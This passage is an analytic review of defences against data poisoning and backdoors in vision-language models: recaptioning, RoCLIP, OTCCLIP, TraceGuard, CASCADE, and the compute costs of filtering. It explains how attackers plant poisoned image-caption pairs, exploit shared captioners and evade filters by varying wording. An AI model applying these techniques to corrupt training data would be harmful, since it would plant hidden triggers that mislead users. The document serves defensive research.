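A captioning model can repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset, whereas ordinary mistakes in web captions vary. If the model mislabels one kind of altered image as a cat, it will do so wherever such images occur, and a trainer who generates five captions per image may get five differently worded captions about cats. The trainer would then unknowingly produce the varied captions that Carlini and Terzis had to create themselves.

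Several companies may also use the same public captioner, so an attacker can affect all of their models with one set of images. The captioner itself may have been tampered with, which the report *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes as a new way to attack image generators. *Shadowcast* poisoned LLaVA-1.5, and Recap-DataComp-1B's captioner is based on that model's design. The first stage of that captioner's training used pairs from LAION and Conceptual Captions, which include some of the same web data that recaptioning is supposed to clean up.

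Using several captioners should help, but how much depends on how the trainer chooses among their captions. Nvidia's image generator SANA has several models caption each image and picks one caption at random, favouring those with a higher CLIP score. Wu and colleagues imitated this with their three captioners. When the choice was close to random, 38% of the adapted poisons got the false caption and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. When the trainer always took the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99% of the poisons got the false caption and the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

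The difference makes sense because the attacker had aimed the alterations at CogVLM and the CLIP scorer, so the other two captioners probably described most of the statues correctly. Choosing at random would often pick one of their captions, while choosing by score would almost always pick CogVLM's, because the alterations made the false caption score higher than the true one.

Keeping a picture only if the captioners agree about its main subject would probably be safer. The images designed to work on many models fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. If the trainer picked one of the three at random, about 58% of these images would get a false caption. If all three had to give the same subject, at most 19% could get through, because the rest don't fool CogVLM. An attacker could make up for this by planting more images or targeting all three captioners, so the check would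 make an attack harder but not impossible. Wu and colleagues think CogVLM was fooled less often because its image encoder differs more from the public ones they used to alter the images. Captioners with different image encoders are therefore more useful than several versions of the same model.

*Nucleus-Image* uses several captioners for a different purpose. A fast one handles most images, and more precise ones handle diagrams and images containing text, where made-up details are more likely. Each image mostly depends on one type of captioner, so this gives little protection against an attacker who has altered ordinary photographs.

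### Comparing the old caption with the new one

The trainer can also compare the machine-written caption with the original web caption, which is still in the dataset. If the web caption mentions a statue and the captioner describes a cat, something is wrong with the pair, and the trainer can drop it. *Sieve* already makes this kind of comparison to select better training data.

An attacker has to control both the image and the web caption to pass this check. Someone who posts the pictures on their own page can do that by giving the altered photo of a statue the alt text "a cat on a step". The buyer of an expired domain can instead look for image addresses whose captions already mention cats. A second captioner still helps, because the attacker has to fool that one too.

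The check would also remove many pairs that recaptioning was meant to save. If a picture of a lighthouse has the web caption "IMG_2041", its new caption may be excellent but will have almost nothing in common with the old one. A simple measure of text similarity might score "Western Kingbird" as a poor match for a description of a small gray and yellow bird, although both captions are right. A trainer could instead ask a language model whether the two captions contradict each other, and keep the pair if the web caption is merely uninformative. This would lose fewer rare subjects, but someone would have to test how often the language model is wrong.

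### Re-pairing images during training

A trainer can also break up false pairs without writing new text, by giving images other captions from the same dataset. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced a method that does this, RoCLIP, which preceded SafeCLIP and came from the same researchers. RoCLIP does not filter the data before training, but it addresses the same weakness that recaptioning does.

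In most epochs, RoCLIP trains on the original pairs, with random changes to both the image (such as crops and altered colours) and the text. In every third epoch, it replaces each image's caption with the one whose embedding is closest to the image's, chosen from a changing pool of captions equal to about 2% of the dataset. A clean photo of a lighthouse will often get another caption about a lighthouse or the sea. Early in training, the model has not yet learned the false link between the poisoned photo and teapots, so that photo is unlikely to get a teapot caption. In one test, the team paired a picture of a deer with 15 captions about trucks, and the matching step generally chose captions that were not about trucks.

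On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, targeted poisoning succeeded for 15 of 16 images without a defence and for two with RoCLIP. RoCLIP also cut a backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. Some of this protection came from the random changes to images and text. In an experiment with 100,000 pairs, those changes alone cut a backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33% and targeted poisoning's from 75% to 12.5%. Adding the caption pool stopped the remaining targeted attacks.

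The caption pool makes the model less accurate on clean data, probably because the pool is too small to cover rare subjects. Many ImageNet classes have fewer than 30 suitable captions in a million, so a pool of 20,000 would contain fewer than 0.6 on average for each of these classes. As a result, an orchid image may have a caption about some other flower for a third of its training.

OTCCLIP, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, tries to choose the new captions more carefully. RoCLIP compares one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption. OTCCLIP compares each small patch of the image with each word or word fragment, which gives a grid of similarities $s_{uv}$. It then looks for the cheapest way to match all the patches with all the words:

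$$M = \min_{T}\ \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})$$

Here $T_{uv}$ is how much of patch *u* is assigned to word *v*, and every patch and every word must be fully assigned. The full formula has an extra term that makes it faster to solve. OTCCLIP gives each image the caption with the lowest matching cost from a pool of 10,000. A caption that fits only the most prominent object therefore does worse than one that also accounts for the background. OTCCLIP also uses the matching cost as an additional training loss, which limits the harm when the chosen caption fits only part of the picture.

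Zhang and colleagues tested all these methods on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with up to 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. The last column is the average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets.

| Method | Targeted poisoning | Small patch | True captions with a trigger | Blended picture | Warped image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.8% | 93.3% | 71.0% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 10.4% |
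| RoCLIP | 56.3% | 11.7% | 5.3% | 23.7% | 26.3% | 9.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 11.7% |
| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.1% |

OTCCLIP stopped nearly every attack and was also the most accurate. The accuracy comparison is uncertain, though, because the figures for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those Yang and colleagues published two years earlier after 24 epochs of training, while Zhang and colleagues trained OTCCLIP for 32. All of these models are very weak by current standards, so it's hard to know how they would differ if trained on a billion pairs. OTCCLIP needs extra computation for every match, which its developers acknowledge could be a problem on large datasets.

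The results for RoCLIP show how much a defence's success can depend on the test. Targeted poisoning succeeded against it 12.5% of the time in its developers' main experiment, 56.3% in this one, and 70.8% with the fluent captions of *ToxicTextCLIP*. The OTCCLIP tests did not include those captions. Their false captions came from existing data or followed standard templates.

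## Patterns shared across many pairs

A careful attacker can make every poisoned pair look ordinary on its own, but the poisoned pairs must still work together to teach the model what the attacker wants. *TraceGuard*, the filter that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed to exploit this. It compares each pair with the rest of the dataset and removes a group of pairs that have something unusual in common.

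### Why poisons might have to share something

The argument starts from what an attack must achieve. Let *J* measure how strongly a model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, such as calling lighthouses teapots. The attack succeeds if adding the poisons to the training data raises *J* by at least some amount κ. Li and colleagues approximate the increase as

$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon \sum_{z} I(z)$$

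Here ε is the poison rate, and *z* is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a yellow star or a false link between lighthouses and teapots. *I(z)* is the combined push that the poisons with this pattern give the model, and *R* is whatever the sum leaves out. If *R* is smaller than κ, at least one of the *m* patterns must satisfy

$$I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\, m}$$

So some group of poisons must push the model in the same direction. To see why this might show before training, consider one linear layer of the model. Each example *i* changes the layer through its gradient $g_i$, and the agreement between two gradients splits into two factors:

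$$\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \langle h_i, h_j\rangle\,\langle \delta_i, \delta_j\rangle$$

The vector $h_i$ represents the example as it enters the layer, and $\delta_i$ gives the direction of the example's effect on the layer's output. Poisons with the same target should have similar $\delta_i$, so if their representations are also similar, their gradients add up. A curator can't compute $\delta_i$ before training, but can compare representations from an existing encoder and count repeated phrases.

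The first step is true almost by definition, since an attack that doesn't change the model has failed. The assumption that *R* is small is less safe, because *R* includes interactions between examples, which can be large. In the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, for example, adding clean images made a backdoor much stronger even though the poisons stayed the same.

The claim that poisons share a pattern is hard to refute, partly because the definition of a pattern is so broad that the poisons need not have any words or pixels in common. The claim is less useful when there are very few poisons, because there is little or nothing to compare. Attacks sometimes succeeded with three poisons in Carlini and Terzis's work and with only one in *ImgTrojan*.

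Clean pairs also share patterns, so a shared pattern doesn't prove poisoning, even though the argument by Li and colleagues implies that successful poisons have one. The birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions, for instance, were probably not an attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted realistic hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, and the trained model then tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled. The researchers also found triggers in unaltered data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a test picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball. They conclude that no method can separate triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack.

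### The six measures

TraceGuard uses a frozen CLIP model to embed every image and text, then finds each pair's 10 nearest neighbours, once by image and once by text. Neighbor Support, which supplies two of the six measures, checks whether neighbours found one way also match the other way. For pair *i*, with image $x_i$ and text $y_i$, the image-to-text version is

$$S_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,N_{\text{image}}(i)} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

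where *k* is 10, $N_{\text{image}}(i)$ is the set of nearest images and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. As in *LEMoN*, a lighthouse photo with a caption about a teapot stands out from its neighbours, here with a low value. The text-to-image version finds the nearest texts and compares their images with $x_i$.

Three other measures build on this idea:

- **Neighbor Disagreement** starts from a pair and moves to its image neighbours, then to their text neighbours. It then takes the two steps in the opposite order and measures how far apart the two sets of destinations are.
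- **Image-Text Support Gap** takes the neighbours found by image and subtracts the similarity of their texts from the similarity of their images. It does the reverse for neighbours found by text and keeps the larger gap.
- **Text-Span Erasure Gain** deletes one short phrase at a time from the text and recomputes the image-to-text support. If deleting "blue teapot" makes the rest of the caption fit the neighbours much better, the gain is large.

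The sixth measure, Text-Span Frequency, counts repeated phrases:

$$F(i) = \max_{z\,\in\,\text{phrases}(y_i)} \frac{\text{number of pairs whose text contains } z}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

It records only the most common phrase in each text, so "a photo of" can score as high as anything an attacker repeats.

Li and colleagues tested whether these measures respond to poison by making weak and intermediate versions of five attacks without changing the number of poisons. For *Shadowcast*, the weak, intermediate and original versions succeeded 10%, 55% and 97% of the time. As the attacks got stronger, the poisons' scores moved further from those of the clean pairs, which is good evidence that the measures track something the attacks depend on. But no single measure worked for every attack. With a threshold that removed 5% of clean pairs, Neighbor Disagreement caught 90% of the *Shadowcast* poisons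 and 75% of those from MP-Nav, while the best measure for BadCLIP caught only 28%.

The link to the gradient argument is less clear. Li and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much individual examples reinforced an attack, then compared the estimates with the six measures. For BadCLIP, the rank correlation reached 0.76. Text-Guided Backdoor combines an ordinary word with faint changes to the pictures. For that attack, the correlation never exceeded 0.26, yet TraceGuard stopped it almost completely. The filter may therefore work for reasons that the derivation doesn't capture.

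### From six measures to one removed set

TraceGuard converts each measure to a percentile, with 100 the most suspicious, and builds five rankings:

1. The geometric mean of the two Neighbor Support percentiles
2. The higher of Erasure Gain and Frequency
3. The higher of Erasure Gain and Support Gap
4. Neighbor Disagreement alone
5. The highest of all six percentiles

It then picks the ranking whose top pairs most often rank high in the others. It makes a first cut of that ranking with the contrast rule described earlier, choosing from fixed fractions between 1% and 70% of the data.

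TraceGuard next checks whether the selected pairs share a pattern. If a phrase is common among them but rare in the whole dataset, it forms a new set from every pair with that phrase, including pairs below the first cutoff. If it finds no such phrase, it looks for a measure on which scores drop sharply after a small top group, and uses that group as a new set. It then removes the new set that stands out most, or the original selection if no new set qualifies.

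This step helps a lot against some attacks. For MP-Nav, it raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and cut the FPR from 20.1% to 4.4%. Moving a threshold along one ranking can't raise recall and lower the FPR at the same time. Keeping the rankings separate also helped. When Li and colleagues instead averaged the six percentiles and removed the same number of pairs, the five attacks they tried still succeeded 24% to 100% of the time.

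### Nineteen attacks

Li and colleagues compared four filters on 19 poisoned datasets. The datasets were used for training CLIP-type models, fine-tuning vision-language models and testing two attacks originally built for image-only models. The table shows recall for nine attacks and the averages over all 19 datasets. VDC asks a vision-language model questions about each picture, and the local-outlier detector is by Huang and colleagues.

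| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | Local outliers | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Small patch as a trigger | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 13.2% | 99.2% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 7.9% | 14.8% | 3.8% | 100% |
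| *Shadowcast* | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| **Mean recall, all 19** | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| **Mean FPR, all 19** | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

Filtering by CLIP score caught more than 93% of the poisons in six of the attacks and at most 26% in the other thirteen. The six include the attacks with plainly wrong captions. On *Shadowcast* and MP-Nav, where the text fits the picture, the filter did worse than deleting 5% of the pairs at random.

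VDC had the best average recall of the older filters, but it removed nearly a quarter of the clean pairs. Against targeted poisoning, it caught 32% of the poisons and removed 31% of the clean pairs, about what random deletion would do.

A phrase repeated across training texts can expose poisoned pairs even when the images are unaltered. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks, one of which uses an ordinary object as the trigger and plants the same phrase in every altered text. Checks for altered pixels would find nothing, but TraceGuard caught all the poisoned pairs without removing a clean one.

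After training on the data that TraceGuard kept, the attack measure was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks and at most 10% for 17. Two of the attacks had success rates of only 0.02% and 4.4% even without a defence.

The 98.4% depends heavily on the encoder. Li and colleagues repeated the detection test with four other pretrained models, using the same settings. Averaging their figures over the 19 attacks gives a recall of 67% with CLIP's ResNet-50, 72% with CLIP ViT-B/16, 63% with an OpenCLIP model and 28% with SigLIP, a related model from Google. The fixed settings may suit the default encoder, and a curator without known poisons could not tell which encoder works best.

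### Figures that disagree

In a separate test of the measures, the CLIP score caught only 2–13% of the poisons at a 5% false positive rate, mostly because Li and colleagues chose five attacks whose pairs look plausible individually. The main comparison gives similarly low figures, 0–9%, for four of the five.

BadCLIP is the exception, with the gap between 2% and 97.7% already mentioned. Differences in how the poisons were made could explain the gap, but BadCLIP succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence in both tests, which suggests that the poisons were the same. Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.901 for the CLIP score on BadCLIP. This fits the higher figure better, because in the separate test the typical poison scored almost the same as the typical clean pair. One of the BadCLIP results may be wrong.

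The local-outlier detector also did far better in the tests by Chen and colleagues. On Conceptual Captions with 0.3–0.6% poison, it caught at least 93% of the poisons in each of five backdoor attacks, compared with an average of 7.4% here. Some of their figures for it can't be right, however. They report that a cut removing 3.33% of clean pairs catches every poison in the Blended attack. That would rank every poison above 96.67% of clean pairs and make the AUC at least 0.967, but they give 0.845. Even so, the gap between the two studies is too large to take the 7.4% as a fair measure of the detector.

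### High recall can still fail

On *ToxicTextCLIP*, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisons and the attack still worked. Li and colleagues trained further models to find out why:

| What they removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Only the poisons that TraceGuard detected | 79.0% |
| Everything that TraceGuard flagged, clean pairs included | 91.7% |
| Random clean pairs, no poisons | 94.4% |
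| All poisons | 1.6% |

The poisons that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working. Removing clean pairs seems to have strengthened the attack, perhaps because some of those pairs counteracted the false association, but each figure comes from a single trained model.

An attack's success also depends on which poisons remain after filtering. VDC and the CLIP score each caught about 94% of the *ToxicTextCLIP* poisons, but filtering with VDC did not weaken the attack, while filtering with the CLIP score cut its success by about half.

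Li and colleagues also tried to evade their own filter, TraceGuard. When they varied the wording of the poisoned texts, the filter still caught every BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav poison. Altering the images as well could cut its recall on BadCLIP++ to 1%, but doing so also reduced the attack's success without a defence from 87% to 8%. This supports the idea that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack.

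Text-Guided Backdoor did not follow this pattern. Two alternative wordings cut the filter's recall from 100% to 13%, while the undefended attack stayed about as strong. After filtering, the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time, up from 1.6%. These results varied a lot between training runs, but the filter clearly missed most of the poisons.

TraceGuard can also miss some attacks when a dataset contains several, because it removes only one final set. In a mixture of two attacks, it caught every BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the poisons with a patch. In two mixtures of four attacks, it caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons but at least 90% of the poisons from each of the other three attacks.

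### False alarms on clean data

TraceGuard removed 20% of the pairs in a clean mixture drawn equally from four sources, but the share varied widely by source. It removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions, 26% from CIRR, a dataset for image search, and only 6–7% from each of the two parts of COCO.

Khaddaj and colleagues describe this problem. Web captions repeat phrases and often match their pictures loosely, so next to COCO's carefully written ones they look like a group that shares something unusual. Agreement between measures did not reliably prevent this error either. In clean data from Conceptual Captions, TraceGuard removed 43% of the pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three measures. Filtering a crawl of millions of websites this way might remove entire types of site.

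### Rare poisons in a web crawl

TraceGuard missed every BadCLIP++ poison at four poisoning rates below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. Deleting 10% at random would have caught about a tenth of the poisons. In the main comparison, however, TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ poison at a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. The paper does not explain the difference. The low-rate tests used newly sampled data, and the mixtures and the encoder test show that detection of this attack can switch between nearly all poisons and almost none when the test conditions change.

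TraceGuard's rules look poorly suited to a web crawl, where poisons are probably far rarer than in any of these tests. A phrase shared by 300 poisons would appear in 0.3% of the texts in a set of 100,000 pairs, but in only 0.00003% of the texts in a set of a billion, far less often than many ordinary phrases.

The first cut has a similar problem because it selects at least 1% of the data, or 10 million pairs in a billion. Even if it selected all 1,000 poisoned pairs in such a dataset, they would make up 0.01% of the selection, probably too few for a planted phrase to count as common. A sharp drop in scores near the top of a measure could still isolate a small group, but only if unusual but harmless pairs did not score just as high.

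Neighbor Support should degrade less as the dataset grows, because the images nearest a lighthouse will still show lighthouses. However, the number of benign pairs with captions like "IMG_2041" grows with the dataset, and the number of poisoned pairs may not.

A curator could group pairs by caption subject and filter each group separately, which would raise the poison rate in the groups where poisons are concentrated. If 1,000 poisons all have captions about teapots and the crawl has a million such captions, the rate in that group is 0.1%, compared with 0.0001% across the full billion-pair crawl. Nobody seems to have tried this with TraceGuard.

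The largest dataset that Li and colleagues tested had 591,753 examples, about 0.06% of a billion. They promise to release their code when the paper is accepted, and no independent replication seems to exist yet.

### Other ways to use what poisons share

CASCADE, the two-stage filter by Chen and colleagues, relies on a narrower pattern. In most backdoor attacks, the poisoned captions all concern the same target, so their embeddings lie close together. After the first stage has measured how badly each caption fits its image, CASCADE takes the 100 worst-fitting pairs as a sample of probable poison. It then compares the caption of every uncertain pair with those 100 captions and computes

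$$A = 1 - \text{average similarity to the 100 captions}$$

A low value means the caption resembles the suspected poison. The method computes the same value for each of the 100 captions against the other 99 to set the cut-off. If the 100 captions are representative of the poison, a curator can choose in advance what share of the poisons in the uncertain group the filter may miss, say 5%.

In nine attacks on Conceptual Captions at a 0.5% poison rate, CASCADE had to remove an average of 5.8% of clean pairs to catch every poisoned pair, compared with 45.8% for the CLIP score. In the five attacks tested at poison rates from 0.3% to 0.6%, recall stayed above 98%. When attackers knew the method and varied their captions, the share of clean pairs removed rose to about 11%.

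In these tests, 92–98 of the 100 worst-fitting pairs were poisoned, but in a crawl with one poison per million pairs, none of them might be. CASCADE still worked when 80% of the sampled pairs were clean, but if the sample contained no poison, it would target captions that resemble ordinary junk. Chen and colleagues did not test *Shadowcast* or MP-Nav, whose poisoned images match their captions and should therefore pass the first stage.

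Khaddaj and colleagues propose another assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, so a defence would have no reason to single out the trigger. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10. For detection they use an approximation that needs less compute, but even that seems far from feasible for a billion pairs.

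A curator who already has a few confirmed poisons can search for others like them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares every image with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned, and gives the most weight to the most similar verified examples. On CIFAR-10, this found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of attacks without a trigger and discarded less than 2% of the data. The tests used labelled images, not captioned ones. Getting the first confirmed poisons is also difficult, and the paper cites a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered pictures and correct labels.

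The first examples might come from a model that has already produced a bad answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a bad answer from a fine-tuned language model back to the training examples that caused it. In a test with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, comparing gradients worked poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. A trainer would have to notice the bad answer first, so this can only help clean the data for the next model.

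## What filtering costs in data and compute

TraceGuard took three to four hours on its largest test dataset, which had 591,753 examples. Li and colleagues measured 79–107 minutes for computing embeddings and first scores, and 111–128 minutes for choosing what to remove. A billion pairs is about 1,700 times as many. If the time grows in proportion, the same machine would need 5,400 to 6,600 hours, or seven to nine months. In their tests, the time spent choosing what to remove grew more slowly than the dataset, so the total might be as low as 2,500 hours.

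### What a GPU-hour costs

Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which companies rent by the hour. Nvidia's H100 is a common choice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short rentals usually cost more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for a company that rents out GPUs, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and a median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97.

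The dollar figures in this section assume a rental price of $3.40 per GPU-hour. Some of the timings come from the A100, an older and slower GPU that usually rents for less, so the costs based on those timings are somewhat too high.

### One billion pairs, step by step

Before a filter can check an image, it has to load and decode the file, which can take longer than the check. Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, ran a small picture detector over 394 million scanned book pages. This took 16 days on four GPUs, which ran at about 47% of their capacity because loading and preparing the scans took 89.5% of the time. Web images are smaller and should load faster, but it still makes sense to run several checks while each image is in memory.

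Hashing adds almost no compute. If the average image is 50 kilobytes, a billion images take up 50 terabytes. One processor core hashing 500 megabytes a second, an assumed but ordinary speed, would finish in about 28 hours.

In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a fairly small image encoder to embed 298 million LAION images in 23.7 GPU-hours and 130 million DataComp images in 17, or 80 to 130 GPU-hours per billion images. ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model used in DataComp's best filter, needs about four times as much computation per pair, judging by the training budgets that Gadre and colleagues published. Computing CLIP scores for a billion pairs would therefore take roughly 340 to 550 GPU-hours, plus a little for the captions.

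Each ViT-L/14 embedding has 768 numbers. At two bytes per number, the image and text embeddings of a billion pairs take up about 3 terabytes. Storing them costs about $70 a month at an assumed 2.3 cents per gigabyte.

**Neighbour search and deduplication.** Curators sort the images into clusters and compare them only within each cluster, as in SemDeDup. Liang and colleagues sorted theirs into 50,000 clusters in about 7 GPU-hours. With 50,000 clusters, a billion images would need about 25 trillion comparisons to set up the clusters, 50 trillion to assign every image to one, and 10 trillion within clusters if they are of equal size. At the speed their timing implies, this would take about 20 GPU-hours, though very uneven clusters might double that. The image generator *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) uses a similar method with 16,000 clusters, which removes about 20% of its candidate images as near-copies.

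Huang and colleagues used an outlier detector to score the 2.3 million available pairs of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four A100s, or one GPU-hour. On the same hardware, ABL took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation took 11.2. The detector compares each image with a random batch, so its running time should grow in proportion to the dataset's size. For a billion pairs, it would need about 430 GPU-hours, compared with 7,100 for ABL and 19,500 for Cognitive Distillation.

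These times exclude training the model that first has to learn the backdoor. That training took about 100 GPU-hours, a hundred times as long as the scoring. Huang and colleagues made 30 passes over the data, and 30 passes over a billion pairs would take about 43,000 GPU-hours.

Fewer passes may be enough, since Yang and colleagues, who developed SafeCLIP, found that one pass was enough to make poisoned pairs look like clean ones. One pass over a billion pairs with a ViT-B/16 model would take about 840 GPU-hours, based on an estimate by Liang and colleagues. They also trained on images of 112 by 112 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which would cut the time to about 110 GPU-hours. However, a trigger 16 pixels wide would shrink to 8, and the model might not learn it. Nobody seems to have tested the detector with a first model trained with so little compute.

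**Questions to a vision-language model.** Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters, running on one H100, can read 30,000 tokens a second and write 10,000. These are round figures that a curator should replace with measurements. In the LLaVA-1.5 design, an image takes 576 tokens, so an image and a short question come to about 600. Asking one question about each of a billion pairs would take 5,600 GPU-hours. Asking seven separate questions per pair, about as many as Zhu and colleagues used, would take 39,000 GPU-hours. If the software keeps the processed image in memory between questions, the total falls to about 7,000.

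**Recaptioning.** Li and colleagues limited captions to 128 tokens in Recap-DataComp-1B, so its 1.3 billion captions total at most 166 billion tokens. Generating captions for a billion images would take up to 3,600 GPU-hours, and processing the images would take another 5,600. The actual captions were much shorter than the limit, so generating them would probably take about half as long.

Li and colleagues decided against OpenAI's GPT-4V because they expected its fees to raise the cost more than 10,000-fold. That looks too high. If each caption cost one cent, a billion would cost $10 million, about 300 times the estimate here. Even $10 million is far too much for most curators.

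### Compared with training the model

Gadre and colleagues trained their largest CLIP model on 12.8 billion examples, using 512 A100s for 81 hours. That is about 41,500 GPU-hours, or $141,000 at $3.40 per GPU-hour.

| Operation on one billion pairs | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of that training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate search, after embedding | 20 | $70 | under 0.1% |
| CLIP scores (ViT-L/14) | 340–550 | $1,200–1,900 | about 1% |
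| Outlier scores, without the first model | 430 | $1,500 | 1% |
| First model for the outlier scores | 840–43,000 | $2,900–146,000 | 2–104% |
| TraceGuard, if it uses one GPU | 2,500–6,600 | $8,500–22,000 | 6–16% |
| One question per pair | 5,600 | $19,000 | 13% |
| Recaptioning | up to 9,200 | $31,000 | 22% |
| Seven separate questions per pair | 39,000 | $133,000 | 94% |

Training on H100s would take fewer hours, so for most rows the true share is higher, perhaps double. The pool is also usually much larger than the filtered dataset. Computing CLIP scores for all 12.8 billion pairs in the DataComp pool would take 4,400 to 7,000 GPU-hours, which is 10–17% of the training run. Recaptioning the whole pool would take nearly three times as long as training, so it makes sense to recaption only the pairs that pass the filter, as Li and colleagues did.

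Training methods that resist poisoned data also need extra compute. Zhang and colleagues point out that SafeCLIP marks about 75% of the data as risky and trains on both the original and an altered copy of each risky pair, which nearly doubles the training set. For a model of this size, that could take more compute than any filter in the table. Their own method, OTCCLIP, takes slightly longer than RoCLIP but much less time than SafeCLIP.

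The compute needed for training also limits how well anyone can test a filter. At DataComp's smallest scale, with a pool of 12.8 million pairs, training a model and running the benchmark take about four H100-hours, according to *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026). Huang and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take 6,700 GPU-hours. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to measure one attack success rate, and training that many at DataComp's largest scale would cost about $4.5 million.

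### What a model loses with the data

Many pairs are lost before any filter runs because their links no longer work. Researchers could download only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool, and Liang and colleagues could download 130 million of the 192 million pairs in a filtered subset. Each dataset lost about 30% of its pairs, several times the share a cautious poison filter removes.

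The effect of further losses depends on what the filter removes and on how clean the data already was:

| Dataset | Removed pairs | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 2.3 million | 10%, the strongest outliers | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| DataComp, 12.8 million | 70%, the lowest CLIP scores | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| DataComp, 12.8 million | 89%, by image content and CLIP score | 2.5% | 3.9% |
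| DataComp, 128 million | 70%, the lowest CLIP scores | 17.6% | 27.3% |
| DataComp after a strict quality filter, 130 million | 50%, at random | 66.2% | 64.5% |

The figures for Conceptual Captions are averages over eight poisoned versions of the dataset. Average accuracy over seven test sets went from 21.7% to 21.6%. Huang and colleagues also tried removing 5% and other shares, and accuracy again hardly changed. They found that many of the outliers were useless anyway, such as placeholders for photographs that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

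A filter can therefore remove a lot of harmful data from a raw crawl, but a curated dataset has little junk left, so most of what a filter removes from it is useful. In the last row, Liang and colleagues trained both models on the same number of examples. One model drew a new random half of the data for each pass, and the other, which used the same half throughout, scored 1.7 points lower. Strict filtering also does more harm when the pool is small. In DataComp's smallest pool, combining two filters cut 89% of the data, which left only 1.4 million pairs, and did worse than a 70% cut. The same combination did best in the pool of 1.28 billion pairs.

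Removing data hurts accuracy on rare subjects more than the ImageNet average shows. Liang and colleagues also tried removing half of the data mostly from the largest clusters and repeating pictures from the small ones. This gave 43.7% accuracy on a test of 290 rare categories, compared with 35.5% when they removed a fixed half at random. A poison filter could similarly limit the damage by capping the share it removes from any small cluster. Repeating rare pictures, however, would also repeat any poisons among them.

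### Whose pictures the filter removes

*Who's in and who's out?* audited the CLIP-score filter on the DataComp pool. The researchers inferred people's characteristics from the images and captions, then compared removal rates across groups. The filter removed pairs related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men more often than others, and it kept pairs related to Western countries more often than those related to other regions. Some of these groups were already rare in the pool, and the filter made them rarer, which the audit calls exclusion amplification. Stock-photo sites and American and British news sites passed far more often than average.

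The labels come from automatic tools, which make mistakes, and the audit covers a quality filter that removes 70% of the pool. A poison filter that removes 5% would do less damage overall but could be just as uneven. TraceGuard, for instance, removed very different shares of clean pairs from different sources.

DataComp's basic rules keep only English captions, so they discard every accurate caption in Swahili or Polish. LAION's multilingual scoring avoids this. A curator who compares removal rates across subjects to protect against attacks should therefore compare them by language and region too.

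### Cheap checks first

The usual way to save money is to run the cheapest checks on everything and the expensive ones only on what is left. Mendez and colleagues did this with their book scans. They decided against running a vision-language model over every page because most libraries could not afford it, and used a detector with 2.4 million parameters instead. They set it to accept doubtful pictures, which gave 43.7 million detections. A stricter confidence cut-off later reduced these to 28.1 million, and removing duplicates left 22.6 million.

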